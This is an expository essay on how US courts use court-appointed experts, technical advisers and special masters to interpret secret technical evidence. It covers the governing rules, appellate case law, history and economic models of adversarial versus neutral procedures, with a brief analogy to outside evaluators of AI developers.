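# Court-appointed neutral experts and special masters as interpreters of secret technical evidence

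## Court-appointed neutrals and the problem of secret technical evidence

Courts sometimes decide cases that depend on technical material that the judge and jury cannot understand and that one party may not be allowed to see, such as source code (the program text that programmers write), a chemical formula or an intelligence file. Normally each side hires and pays a specialist, called a party expert, who studies the evidence and explains it in court, where the other side's lawyer questions them. This works badly when the evidence is difficult, because lay people have trouble telling which specialist is right, and it may not work at all when the evidence is secret, because one side's specialist cannot study it.

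A court can appoint a neutral, someone who assists the court and does not serve either party, to examine secret technical evidence and explain it to the judge or jury. American federal courts use court-appointed experts, technical advisers and special masters in this way, but the three differ considerably in what they may do with the secrets they learn.

### Understanding and access

Saks (2023) describes an "expert dilemma" for lay people. Courts call in specialists because jurors lack their knowledge, but the same lack of knowledge prevents jurors from judging how much of the testimony is accurate, or which of two conflicting specialists is more candid. Saks considers relying on which witness seems credible more an illusion than a solution. Judges are not much better off. In *Experts in the Courthouse*, Kaplan (2005), a federal trial judge in New York, told an audience of antitrust lawyers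 that judges frequently have to rule on technical matters beyond their knowledge, often long before trial and so before anyone has cross-examined the experts.

Kaplan's example of good help dates from 1950. Judge Charles Wyzanski had a large antitrust case against the United Shoe Machinery Corporation, and he took on a young Harvard economist, Carl Kaysen, as his law clerk (a judge's legal assistant). Kaysen sat through the trial every day and discussed the case with the judge several times a week. Wyzanski later recalled that Kaysen had shown him why pieces of evidence mattered and had led him to ask witnesses questions he would not otherwise have asked. Kaysen only helped the judge understand testimony that the lawyers on both sides had also heard.

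Access to secret technical evidence is separate from the ability to understand it. A court-appointed lawyer may not need engineering knowledge to review a company's confidential files and report what is in them, which spares the company from handing them to a rival. Hartman and Krevans (2013), in *Counsel Courts Keep*, a guide to neutrals in patent cases by two practicing lawyers, observe that special masters are almost always lawyers, whose technical training, if they have any, often stops at a bachelor's degree. Such a person may be unable to follow a large program even with full access to it.

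Even in trade secret disputes, judges seem to have wanted help understanding technical evidence more than access to it. For *Court-Appointed Experts*, a study for the Federal Judicial Center (the research arm of the federal courts), Cecil and Willging (1993) interviewed judges who had appointed experts. Twelve of the appointments the judges described were of engineers in patent and trade secret cases. In one, two employees had left a company to start a competitor, and their old employer accused them of taking its proprietary software. The engineers usually interpreted technical information for the judge, mostly in trials without a jury and with the parties' agreement. Medical experts in injury cases were instead appointed to resolve disagreements between the parties' own doctors.

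The distinction matters because the usual check on a neutral depends on both sides seeing the material. The party that stands to lose by a neutral's mistake then has a strong reason to look for it and an expert who can find it. If one side cannot see the material, much of that check is lost, and a judge who could not choose between two party experts is no better able to tell whether a single neutral is right.

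### Three kinds of neutral

A court-appointed expert is an expert witness whom the judge names under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge may choose someone the parties agree on or anyone else who is willing. The expert must tell the parties of any findings. Any party may then question the expert under oath before trial, call the expert to testify, and cross-examine the expert. The judge decides whether the jury learns who made the appointment.

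A technical adviser is a specialist who teaches the judge in private. The adviser gives no evidence, so nobody normally cross-examines the adviser. No federal rule covers the role, and judges appoint advisers under their inherent power to get the help they need. Kaplan likens the adviser to a specially trained law clerk who answers questions as they come up, points out where the parties' experts agree, and explains which assumptions cause them to disagree.

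A special master carries out defined tasks that the court delegates, such as reviewing documents, holding hearings or proposing findings. Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge's order must state the master's duties, when the master may talk privately with the judge or a party, what record to keep and the terms of pay. Some courts now use the title "special adjudicator" instead. The ABA Journal reported that Maryland, Delaware and Pennsylvania have dropped "master". The American Bar Association has asked for "court-appointed neutral" in the federal rules, and the federal rules committee kept that change on its agenda for further study in October 2024, according to the U.S. Courts page *Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals (24-CV-J)*.

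| | Court-appointed expert | Technical adviser | Special master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Rule 706 and the court's inherent power | Inherent power only | Rule 53 and the judge's appointing order |
| What the neutral may see | Whatever the judge's assignment covers | The evidence the parties have put forward; no independent fact-finding | Whatever the order covers; a master who holds an evidentiary hearing can compel evidence |
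| Do the parties get the report? | Yes, the expert must advise them of any findings | Usually there is no report, though some appeals courts want a report or a record of the advice | Yes, unless the court orders otherwise |
| Cross-examination | Yes, by any party | No | Rule 53 has no provision for it; the parties can object, and the judge usually decides the objections afresh |
| Who pays | The parties, in shares the judge sets; public funds in criminal cases | No federal rule on the point | The parties, or a fund within the court's control |

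The court-appointed expert is the easiest of the three to challenge, which also makes the role the hardest to reconcile with secrecy. An expert who has read one company's code has to report findings to the rival and answer the rival's questions about them. The parties can agree to give up these rights. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Willging 1986), a Federal Judicial Center paper, cites a Tennessee case between two software firms, SAS Institute and S&H Computer Systems, in which the parties waived their right to see the expert's report and conclusions, apparently so that the expert could report directly to the judge. But both parties must agree to a waiver, and a party that suspects the worst of its opponent's code has little reason to do so.

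A technical adviser keeps secrets safer, but Hartman and Krevans point out that the parties cannot answer advice they never hear and may find nothing on the record to attack on appeal. A judge can reject a law clerk's bad advice because the judge knows more law, but an engineer advising the judge knows more about the technology than the judge does. The special master falls somewhere in between. Rule 53 allows the judge to withhold the master's report from the parties, and that brief exception is about as close as either rule comes to addressing secret evidence.

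### Kinds of secrecy, and what courts do about them

Proprietary evidence is material that a company keeps secret for commercial reasons. Its value often depends on competitors not having it, so a company may be willing to show a judge or an independent specialist what it would never show a rival's engineers. Classified evidence is material that a government keeps secret for national security, and it is open only to people who hold a security clearance and need to know the specific material. A court can order a company to show its code to a neutral specialist of the court's choosing, but that specialist generally needs a clearance from the executive branch before reading classified files.

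Courts usually protect proprietary material with a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. A common version gives access to the other side's outside lawyers and party experts but not to its employees. Where that is enough, the court does not need a neutral to solve a problem of access. Vance (2025), the committee's chair, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules* that a protective order covering material exchanged before trial does not by itself justify sealing that material once it is filed in court, because a different standard applies to filings. The committee considered adding this distinction to the rules but decided against it because the case law already made it clear enough.

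In camera review means that the judge, or someone acting for the judge, inspects the material in private. It is the simplest way to give the court access, but it does not help a judge who cannot read source code to understand the code.

Ex parte contact is communication with the judge or the neutral while the other party is absent. Courts distrust it because the absent party cannot correct what it does not hear. Rule 706 lets the judge instruct the expert in writing, with a copy on file, or at a conference the parties can join. Willging concludes that the judge may not assign the expert's duties at a private meeting, and that a party should not talk to the expert alone either. Wyzanski was more relaxed about Kaysen, his economist. When defense lawyers objected, he replied that he did not have to notify them when he read books on economics. Some ex parte contact is hard to avoid with secret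 evidence, because the neutral must ask the owner any questions about the material, and the other side cannot be in the room for the answers.

### From the court's own experts to Rule 706

English courts used neutral experts long before they had party experts. Rosenthal (1935), in *The Development of the Use of Expert Testimony*, describes two early ways of getting specialized knowledge into a trial. One was to fill the jury with people who had it. In the fourteenth century, juries of tradesmen and craftsmen decided whether the mesh of a fishing net was too small, whether a tanner had spoiled the hides, and whether wine was false. The other was for the court to summon skilled people itself. In 1353 judges had the sheriff bring surgeons from London to help them decide whether a wound amounted to mayhem, a crime of maiming. In 1493 a chief justice cited an earlier case in which the court sent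 for masters of grammar to learn the Latin for "fine" gold, but they did not know it. These early experts most probably advised the judges, who passed on to the jury what they saw fit.

Jurors in that period were supposed to know the facts of a case already or find them out. As they came to rely on witnesses instead, skilled people became witnesses too, and the parties began to call them. In a murder trial of 1678, the prosecution and the defense each had physicians. Historians do not quite agree on when the change happened. James (1960), in *Jurors' Evaluation of Expert Psychiatric Testimony*, says judges had given up their own experts by the middle of the seventeenth century. Rosenthal finds the party system firmly in place only in the eighteenth century, and mentions that Chief Justice Holt was still consulting two London merchants on his own initiative in the early 1700s. The leading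 case, Folkes v. Chadd (1782), concerned why a harbor was filling up. Lord Mansfield allowed the engineer Smeaton, whom one of the parties had called, to give his opinion of the cause, reasoning that only men of science could judge it.

Conflicting scientific testimony has been a regular feature of English trials for at least two centuries, according to Golan, in *The history of scientific expert testimony in the English courtroom*, and lawyers and scientists have argued over it for at least 150 years. The best-known American complaint came from Learned Hand, later a celebrated appeals judge, who wrote in 1901 that the law plainly ought to use expert knowledge and that the only question was how to do it best. Hand could see historical reasons why the parties had come to call the experts, but he called the practice an anomaly and did not think those reasons justified it.

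*Research on Fed. R. Civ. P. 53 from subcommittee member Greg Whitehair* (2016) traces the use of masters from the English court of chancery through nineteenth-century federal practice to the civil rules of 1938. A full federal scheme for court-appointed experts followed in 1946, but it covered only criminal cases. Congress extended it to civil cases with Rule 706 in January 1975. In their notes to the rule, the drafters complained that lawyers shopped for experts, that some experts sold their opinions, and that reputable people stayed away from court as a result. They knew of the objection that a court's expert acquires an aura of infallibility. They also knew that judges seldom appointed one, but hoped that the mere possibility of an appointment would have a sobering effect on party experts.

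Secrecy plays hardly any part in this history. Both sides could inspect the nets, the hides and the harbor, and the notes to Rule 706 discuss schemes for impartial medical testimony but do not mention trade secrets. The rule is the main American instrument for putting a neutral expert before a jury, and it is meant to help with evidence that is hard to understand. Courts have had to improvise when using it to deal with restricted access to evidence.

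### How anyone could tell whether neutrals work

Several kinds of evidence bear on such neutrals, and each has limits. Rules and appeals court decisions establish what a neutral may lawfully do, but not whether the neutral gets the answer right. Theoretical models show when one neutral expert should inform a court better than two partisan ones, though the results depend on assumptions about what the experts want. In surveys, judges have reported how often they appoint experts and how it went. Their satisfaction is some evidence that the appointments worked, but a judge who needed help with the science is poorly placed to evaluate the expert's work. Experiments with mock jurors can isolate the effect of the court choosing the expert, but the cases are simplified and the evidence isn't secret.

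The most relevant evidence comes from records of real disputes over forensic software, commercial code and classified files, but these records are a skewed sample. Cecil and Willging point out that a case that settles before trial is unlikely to leave a published opinion, and those may be the cases where a neutral helps most. When the material stays secret, outsiders also cannot directly check whether the neutral read it correctly. Procedures abroad and in arbitration that let only the neutral see the secret are more informative about access than about juries.

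The same two gaps would separate a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) from a citizen panel (a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who judge a public question after hearing evidence). The closest experience, that of outside evaluators with access to such companies, can show how much a developer will let an outsider see and publish. Evidence on jurors is a better guide to whether a lay panel would understand the outsider's report, or believe it.

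## What the rules and appeals courts allow a neutral to see, say and decide

A judge needs legal authority to have a neutral read secret evidence. Most of that authority comes from Rule 706 and Rule 53, and the rest comes from the courts' inherent power. The Supreme Court recognized that power in 1920 in *Ex parte Peterson*, when it approved the appointment of an auditor.

### Rule 706 on court-appointed experts

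Rule 706 has five parts and has been essentially unchanged since 1975. According to the drafters' notes in the US Code (2012), the 1987 amendments were technical and the 2011 amendments were part of a general restyling of the evidence rules.

Part (a) covers appointment. The judge can act on a party's motion or unprompted, may order the parties to explain why there should be no appointment, and may ask them for names. The expert must consent, so a court cannot force the one engineer who understands an unusual program to serve. A party cannot insist on an appointment either. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, remarked in 2003 that it knew of no circumstances in which a judge must appoint an expert, as long as the judge considers the request thoroughly and explains the decision. A party denied access to its opponent's source code can therefore ask for a neutral expert and be refused.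 Tennessee's stricter version of *Rule 706* ordinarily bars a judge from selecting the expert on issues that a jury will decide.

Part (b) requires the expert to report findings to the parties and lets them question the expert at a deposition (questioning under oath) before trial and again at trial. Even the party that called the expert may cross-examine.

The duty in part (b) covers only the expert's findings, so an expert who has read a company's code need not give the code to the rival. But a lawyer at a deposition will ask how the expert reached the findings, and a truthful answer may disclose the secret. Part (b) has no exception for such answers. A protective order can keep the rival's employees out of the deposition, but a company that accepts this protection could probably have let the rival's lawyers and the rival's own experts read the code from the start.

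Under part (c), the court sets a reasonable fee for the expert. In ordinary civil cases the parties pay it, and the court later charges it like other costs of the case. Public funds cover the fee in criminal cases and in cases where the government has taken someone's property and owes compensation. The drafters added the property exception because an owner who had to pay the expert would end up with less than the compensation the Constitution guarantees.

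Part (d) lets the judge tell the jury that the court appointed the expert. The drafters thought court-appointed experts could not be fully effective without this provision, so they evidently expected the appointment to carry weight with jurors. Researchers have since tested that expectation in mock trials. Part (e) preserves each party's right to call its own experts, so a jury may hear an expert from each side as well as the neutral.

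### Rule 53 on special masters

Judges have been able to delegate work to masters for much longer, and higher courts have been wary of it for almost as long. According to the Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals, an association for people who do this work, masters were clerical earlier in the nineteenth century, but by its end they took evidence and made recommendations. In 1912 the federal equity rules restrained the practice by requiring an "exceptional condition" before a judge could refer any matter to a master.

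The Supreme Court read that phrase strictly in *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), after a trial judge with a crowded calendar had sent two long antitrust cases to a master. As Bloomberg Law's *The When and the Whether* recounts, the Court held that neither congestion nor the expected length of the trials was exceptional. The Court considered complexity a strong reason to keep a case before an experienced trial judge, since a temporary substitute would usually have no judicial experience. That reasoning makes sense for antitrust law, but it is less persuasive when the difficulty is in the source code, where the judge has no experience.

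The rule changed a great deal in 2003. The committee notes in ACAM's *Federal Rule 53* explain that the original rule of 1938 dealt mainly with masters who performed trial functions, while courts had since come to use them for all sorts of work before and after trial. The present version of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows an appointment on three grounds, unless a statute provides otherwise:

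- The parties consent to the duties.
- The judge will decide the issue without a jury, and either some exceptional condition justifies a master or the case needs an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages. The master may then hold trial proceedings and make or recommend findings of fact.
- A matter arises before or after trial that no available judge of the district can deal with effectively and in time.

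Without the parties' consent, a master cannot find facts for a jury. A judge who wants a neutral to explain secret code to jurors has to appoint one under Rule 706, which lets the parties depose and cross-examine them.

Anyone with a relationship to the parties, their lawyers, the case or the court that would disqualify a judge cannot serve as a master, unless they disclose it and the parties and the court agree to the appointment anyway. Before appointing a master, the judge must notify the parties and give them a chance to be heard, and they may suggest candidates. The master can regulate the proceedings and penalize a party that refuses to hand over evidence, but can only recommend that the judge hold a party in contempt.

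The parties normally have 21 days to object to the master's report. The judge must give them an opportunity to be heard, may take more evidence, and can adopt the report, change it, reject it or send it back. The judge decides objections on both fact and law *de novo*, without deferring to the master. With the court's approval, the parties can agree that the judge will overturn the master's findings of fact only for clear error, or in some cases that the findings will be final. The judge overturns the master's procedural rulings only for abuse of discretion.

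Fresh review gives the parties nearly everything they would have had without a master, but only if the judge can redo the master's work. A judge who appointed a master to read two million lines of code is unlikely to read them when a party objects. If the objecting party has not seen the code either, there may be no one who can show where the master went wrong.

### How appeals courts came to regulate technical advisers

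No rule covers technical advisers, so appeals courts have had to work out what an adviser may do, mostly in cases where a losing party complained that it did not know what the adviser had told the judge.

In the First Circuit's *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a doctor at a naval hospital had ignored signs that a baby was in danger and delayed the delivery, and the child, Heather Reilly, suffered severe brain damage. The government admitted liability, so the trial judge, sitting without a jury, only had to decide the damages. Both sides called experts on what Heather might have earned in her lifetime, but the judge wanted an economist of his own and began telephoning candidates without telling the lawyers. In his trial court opinion, he described calling an economist at Brown University and mentioning only an infant injured at birth and a dispute about lost earning capacity. The economist,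 who had already discussed the case with the family's lawyer, asked whether the infant was Heather Reilly. The government learned of the search only because one of its lawyers happened to call the same economist.

The judge then appointed another economist, Arthur Mead, held two short conferences with him, and awarded about $11 million, including about $1.1 million for lost earnings. The government had not objected when the judge announced his plan, but after losing it argued that Rule 706 governed the appointment, so Mead should have had to face the parties' questions. The First Circuit disagreed because the rule refers throughout to "expert witnesses", and Mead was not a witness. The court saw an adviser as a sounding board who helps the judge with the jargon and the theory but contributes no evidence.

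The court nevertheless wanted such appointments to be "hen's-teeth rare". It recommended that judges tell the parties the adviser's name so that they can object, set out the adviser's duties in writing, and have the adviser swear afterwards to having kept to them. It saw no need for a written report, because an adviser who supplies no evidence has no findings to report and no report could capture a freewheeling conversation. In any case, the government had given up its complaint by staying silent.

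The Ninth Circuit's *Association of Mexican-American Educators v. California* (2000) showed how little a judge's private consultations with an expert could leave for an appeals court to review. Minority educators had sued over a basic skills test that California required of its teachers, alleging discrimination. The trial judge appointed Stephen Klein, a specialist in test validation, to help him decide whether the test was valid. Klein was to read the expert testimony, sit in court and confer with the judge privately. The plaintiffs objected that he had worked closely with one of the defendants, the state commission on teacher credentials, and with one of the defense's main experts. The judge overruled them, saying they could examine Klein fully about his views, but he never called Klein to testify, and the plaintiffs lost.

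Ten of the eleven appeals judges upheld the procedure. They agreed with *Reilly* that Rule 706 did not apply, and because the record contained no sign of impropriety, they assumed that the trial judge had done his job properly. Judge Tashima dissented, pointing out that the record could not show whether anything improper had happened because nobody had recorded what Klein said. Klein might have checked the judge's draft for technical errors, or told the judge that the test was valid. Tashima also rejected the comparison of an adviser with a law clerk. Hartman and Krevans repeat the objection to it from his dissent, that a judge cannot filter out bad technical advice.

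Tashima seems to have had the better argument. The majority's presumption would be reasonable if a party could rebut it, but only Klein and the judge knew what Klein had said.

The Federal Circuit soon drew on Tashima's dissent in *TechSearch v. Intel* (2002), a suit accusing Intel of infringing a processor patent. The trial judge had appointed a technical adviser, Dr. Hearn, and ruled for Intel without a trial. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from all over the country, had to apply Ninth Circuit law to the adviser's appointment. It predicted that the Ninth Circuit would require safeguards, and took most of them from the dissent. The Ninth Circuit adopted a nearly identical set two years later, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2016).

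| Safeguard | First Circuit, 1988 | Judge Tashima's dissent, 2000 | Federal Circuit, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the adviser | Name the candidate and let the parties object | Use an open procedure and deal with any claim of bias | The same |
| Duties | Written job description | Define and limit them clearly | The same, presumably in a document that all parties see |
| Outside information | The adviser may not contribute evidence | No advice based on information outside the record | The same, though the adviser may use general knowledge of the field |
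| Account of the advice | No written report needed | A report or some other record | Make the advice explicit, perhaps through a report or record |
| Sworn statement | Afterwards | Not one of his five requirements | An option, before and after |

TechSearch complained that Hearn had done his own research. He had bought computer equipment and software, billed time for "research" and charged the court for telephone calls. The trial judge had also said that Hearn would file a sworn statement at the end confirming that he had complied with the limits, but he did not. The Federal Circuit found the evidence of experiments unconvincing and did not consider the missing statement a reason to reverse. It also refused to fault the judge for not letting the parties question Hearn, because Rule 706 did not apply. The parties therefore could not ask Hearn what the equipment was for, and they had no sworn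 statement that might have explained it.

One of the three appeals judges, Dyk, agreed with the result but suspected that Hearn had influenced the infringement analysis too heavily and that the trial judge might have resolved disputed facts that should have been left for trial. The majority suggested in a footnote that appeals courts take a "hard look" at such rulings. It also wondered whether courts should allow technical advisers at all when the judge decides the facts without a jury, as in both *Reilly* and the California case.

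### Where appeals courts have stepped in

Appeals courts have been less forgiving of neutrals who gather facts in private. *Ruiz v. Estelle* was a long-running lawsuit over conditions in Texas prisons. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ruiz v. Estelle*, the trial judge gave his special masters unrestricted access to prisons and files, and authority to interview all staff and prisoners, hold hearings and make findings. The state appealed, and in 1982 the Fifth Circuit let the appointment stand but limited the effect of the masters' findings. Rule 53 at the time required a judge to accept a master's findings unless they were clearly erroneous. The Fifth Circuit held that this deference could apply to findings from a formal hearing, but not to conclusions a master drew from personal observation or private interviews. The state could respond to evidence presented at a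 hearing but not to an interview it had not heard.

In *Edgar v. K.L.* (1996), the Seventh Circuit removed the trial judge from a suit by patients over conditions in Illinois mental institutions. The judge had appointed a panel of three experts to investigate, met them privately to hear about their methods and conclusions, and refused to let the state's lawyers find out what was said. Federal law disqualifies a judge who has personal knowledge of disputed facts, and the Seventh Circuit held that the private briefings had given him such knowledge. Courtroom testimony is on the record, so a party can challenge it and an appeals court can review it, but there was no record of these conversations.

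In *In re Kensington International* (2004), the Third Circuit applied the same disqualification statute to another judge, this time because of who his advisers were. It ordered him off three of the five large asbestos bankruptcies he was overseeing. He had appointed five advisers, all lawyers or former judges, and consulted them privately. Two of them were also acting for future asbestos victims in a separate bankruptcy, so they had a professional interest in how the law developed on questions before him. The court required only that a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt his impartiality, not proof that the two men had swayed him.

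*Kensington* creates a problem for anyone who wants a neutral with deep knowledge of a small field. The economist in *Reilly* recognized the case from a one-line description, and Klein had worked with one side's expert. The people best able to interpret a specialized technology have often worked for the companies that make it or for their critics. If a judge picks someone with a conflict of interest and talks to that person privately, both the adviser and the judge may be disqualified.

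*United States v. Microsoft* (1998) limited how much of a decision a judge may hand to a neutral. The government claimed that Microsoft had broken an earlier antitrust settlement by requiring computer makers to take its web browser along with Windows 95. The trial judge appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who wrote about the internet, as special master without Microsoft's consent and asked him to propose findings of fact and conclusions of law. Microsoft objected to the reference and to Lessig himself, whom it accused of bias. The D.C. Circuit canceled the reference. It reasoned that judges may use masters for side issues, or to supervise compliance once they have decided who is liable, but that the meaning of the settlement and whether Microsoft had broken it were the whole dispute. As in *La Buy*, complexity did not justify handing those questions to a master.

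### Why secrecy fits these limits badly

These decisions give a judge considerable room for private advice or independent inquiry, but much less for combining the two. An adviser like Mead or Hearn may talk to the judge alone because the adviser is supposed to bring no new facts, only to explain testimony and documents that both sides already have and can argue about. A neutral who inspects code that one side has never seen does bring new facts. If that neutral briefs the judge privately, the arrangement starts to resemble *Edgar*. If the neutral reports conclusions without a hearing, the losing party has the same complaint Texas had in *Ruiz*, and if those conclusions settle who wins, *Microsoft* becomes a problem too.

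If the parties file the code with the court under seal, it becomes part of the record, and an adviser can explain it without violating the wording of the ban on outside information. But this satisfies the reason for the ban only if somebody on the other side can also read the sealed file.

Consent removes most of these difficulties, since the parties may agree to a master's duties and may waive their right to an expert's findings. When they do not agree, a special master under a carefully written order is probably the best legal option. Rule 53 lets the order authorize private communication and lets the judge withhold the report from the parties, and in *In re Department of Defense* the D.C. Circuit let a judge use a master to help with classified files. But Rule 53 also entitles the parties to be heard on the report, and it has no procedure for hearing a party who may not read it.

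It is reasonable to argue for tolerating some unfairness if the alternative is that no one outside the company examines the code. A neutral whose work the other side can only partly test may still be an improvement. The First Circuit's case for informal conversation also has some force, because a judge who must record every naive question may ask fewer of them. Tashima answered that a summary of the advice would be enough, without a transcript of every meeting. This seems a sensible minimum for secret evidence. The neutral could disclose the questions, methods and general conclusions while withholding the code. Such a summary would help the excluded party more in a dispute about the neutral's method than in one about a detail of the code that the summary leaves out.

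### Recent proposals to change the rules

The most relevant proposal of 2025 and 2026 is draft Rule 707, on machine-generated evidence. The federal judiciary published it in August 2025 and took public comments until February 2026. Rule 702 already requires human experts to base their testimony on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The draft would apply the same tests to a machine's output if a party offered it without an expert witness and it would count as expert testimony had a person given it. The draft exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. On the usual timetable for federal rules, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

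The draft would make judges responsible for deciding whether a program is reliable exactly when no witness is available to question about it. A judge would need even more help if the program's owner kept the code secret. But the draft does not require the owner to show the code to anyone or provide for a neutral to inspect it, so a judge would still have to rely on Rule 706, Rule 53 or the inherent power to appoint an adviser.

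The other proposal would replace the word "master" in the federal rules with "court-appointed neutral". The American Bar Association's president requested the change in a letter, *Amendment of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to Substitute the Use* (Smith, 2024). In January 2026 the letter was circulating in Colorado as part of a suggestion to change that state's terminology too. The new title would not change what the neutral may see or whom the neutral must tell.

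## Theoretical models of one neutral expert against two partisan ones

Economists have been modeling courtroom persuasion since the 1980s, and much of the early work favors advocates, meaning party experts and others who present only one side's case. A court that hears two opposed advocates can reach the right answer even if it is naive about their motives, provided that both know the facts and neither can fake evidence. A neutral expert looks better when the parties can lie, when the court has trouble telling a good argument from a bad one, or when only one side has the facts. In disputes over secrets, only one side has the facts, and often the parties can also lie and the court has trouble judging their arguments.

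### Why two advocates can be enough

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assume that a party can prove whatever it says, and that it can withhold facts but not forge them. A court that is skeptical enough and knows what to ask for can then get the truth from a single party, without hearing from a rival. Suppose a manufacturer can prove how reliable its device is on a scale of one to ten. If the court assumes a score of one whenever the manufacturer stays silent, every manufacturer with a better score will prove it.

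A second party with opposite interests can make up for a less sophisticated court. If the court is about to decide wrongly, the party hurt by the mistake has the proof to correct it. Botelho (2001) explains in *Strategic behavior at trial* that even a court that ignores the parties' motives then decides as if it had full information.

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, reached a similar result for evidence that costs money to produce. They compare the evidence to flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the defendant's degree of fault. The parties know p but the jury does not. The plaintiff shows the jury only heads, the defendant shows only tails, and the naive jury treats the combined flips as a random sample.

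A simplified version shows why the jury still gets p right. If it sees H heads and T tails, its estimate of fault is H/(H+T). One more head raises the estimate by about T/(H+T)² and costs the plaintiff c/p on average, where c is the price of a flip. One more tail lowers the estimate by about H/(H+T)² and costs the defendant c/(1−p) on average. If the parties are fighting over one unit of money, each keeps flipping until the gain from another favorable result falls to its average cost. Setting gain equal to cost for each party and dividing the plaintiff's equation by the defendant's gives T/H = (1−p)/p, which makes the jury's estimate exactly p. The party with the better case finds more favorable evidence because that evidence costs it less to find.

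A jury's initial prejudice acts like a few extra heads or tails added to the evidence, and the party it hurts flips more coins to offset it. This works only if both parties choose to produce evidence, and it depends on the kind of prejudice. Botelho describes a later model by Farmer and Pecorino in which prejudice multiplies the weight of one side's evidence. In that model, competition between the parties does not remove the prejudice and can make it worse.

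### Whether a neutral will look hard enough

A neutral's own reasons for investigating play little part in these models. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider a decision-maker who can depart from the status quo in either of two opposite directions. Someone has to search for evidence for each direction. Nobody can observe the searcher's effort, and the reward can depend only on the final decision. If evidence turns up for both directions, it cancels out and the status quo stands.

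Suppose each search succeeds 40% of the time. A single investigator, rewarded for any departure from the status quo, has a 40% chance of the reward after searching in one direction. Searching in the other direction as well raises the chance only to 48%, because two successes cancel out. An investigator who finds evidence for both sides also has a reason to hide the evidence for one of them. If each side instead has its own advocate, who is rewarded only if that side wins, searching raises an advocate's chance of winning from zero to 24%, even though the opponent is searching too. An advocate is therefore much easier to motivate than a lone investigator considering a second search, which adds only 8 percentage points.

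This argument is weaker against a court-appointed expert, whose fee under Rule 706 does not depend on who wins. But a fixed fee does not reward hard work either, so the court has to rely on professional pride and the prospect of cross-examination. The case for advocates also does not depend entirely on paying for decisions. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that can also reward the information provided, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

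Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties (the adversarial procedure) with one who investigates alone (the inquisitorial procedure). Shin assumes that the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, who may know nothing and who can withhold evidence but not falsify it. The adversarial procedure turns out to be strictly better, because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the party more likely to know the facts. If the plaintiff very probably knows what happened and the defendant probably does not, the plaintiff's silence suggests that the facts are bad for the plaintiff. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds nothing cannot draw this kind of inference.

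### When a neutral does better

Shin suspected that the result depended on evidence being verifiable, and *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari 2021) proved that it does. In its model, two opposed parties both know the truth and can misreport it, but bigger lies cost them more. Both tell the truth when the facts clearly favor one side. In close cases they sometimes lie, and the decision-maker sometimes chooses wrongly. A decision-maker who relies on a neutral instead makes fewer of these mistakes, provided the neutral is likely enough to find the facts and precise enough about them. This holds for any finite cost of lying.

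Advocates can also mislead a court without lying about the facts. In Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, everyone has the same evidence and the parties offer rival interpretations of it. The likelihood L of an interpretation is how probable the evidence would be if that interpretation were true. The plaintiff wins with probability

L_P^λ / (L_P^λ + L_D^λ)

where P and D stand for plaintiff and defendant and λ measures how well the court can compare the two. When λ is zero, the court might as well toss a coin. If the plaintiff's interpretation is a quarter as likely as the defendant's, the plaintiff wins 20% of the time when λ is 1 and about 6% when λ is 2.

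If a court has perfect judgment, both sides must offer the most likely interpretation, because anything less likely would lose to it. If the court is imperfect, exaggeration sometimes succeeds, so both parties exaggerate, and decisions lean toward the side whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely. Froeb and colleagues measure this bias against the decisions of a court that can interpret the evidence perfectly itself. Treating a neutral expert as equivalent to that court would be generous, since the expert may also misread the evidence, but the model does describe the problem of a judge who has to choose between two engineers.

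*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an adversarial court, which relies on the most favorable evidence from each side, with an idealized investigator, who takes the average of a sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator is neutral, and neither method is always better. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that advocates deliver a given level of justice at lower social cost, but that a poor defendant may be unable to pay for enough investigation to reach that level.

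### When only one side holds the information

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that competition between strictly opposed parties can be expected to make them reveal everything, but the argument relies on each party being free to reveal the facts whenever it wants. Secrecy removes that freedom, because a party that has never seen its rival's source code cannot reveal what is in it. Its expert can point out gaps in the owner's account or test the product from the outside, but cannot prove that a particular line of code is wrong.

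The coin model suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose the defendant owns a secret device and is 50% at fault, but secrecy makes each flip four times as expensive for the plaintiff. The same calculation gives T/H = 4, so the jury puts the fault at 20%. If the plaintiff cannot flip at all, a naive jury with no prior opinion sees only tails and concludes there was no fault. In a related model, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey's *Information Gatekeepers* also finds that the side with more expensive evidence collects less of it, while the other side collects more. Subjects in their laboratory experiment behaved much the same way.

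A skeptical court might try to do without the rival by requiring the owner to prove that the device is sound or lose the case. This approach follows the single-party result of Milgrom and Roberts, and it works well when the evidence is not secret. When the evidence is a trade secret, however, the owner of a sound device may stay silent because it would rather risk losing the case than give a competitor the design. If the court assumes that a silent owner's device is defective, it punishes honest owners for protecting their secrets, but otherwise dishonest owners can stay silent and pass as honest.

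*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) analyzes this problem, with a secret recipe as one example. Each party may hold its own piece of evidence, and when disclosure is costly, some parties with fairly good evidence withhold it. Adding a second party makes them disclose less, because a party with good evidence expects the other's evidence to move the decision-maker toward the truth anyway, so it gains less from disclosing its own. The decision-maker can be worse off with two opposed parties than with one. In a dispute over code, a rival that learns a little from outside tests could therefore make the owner less willing to disclose the code.

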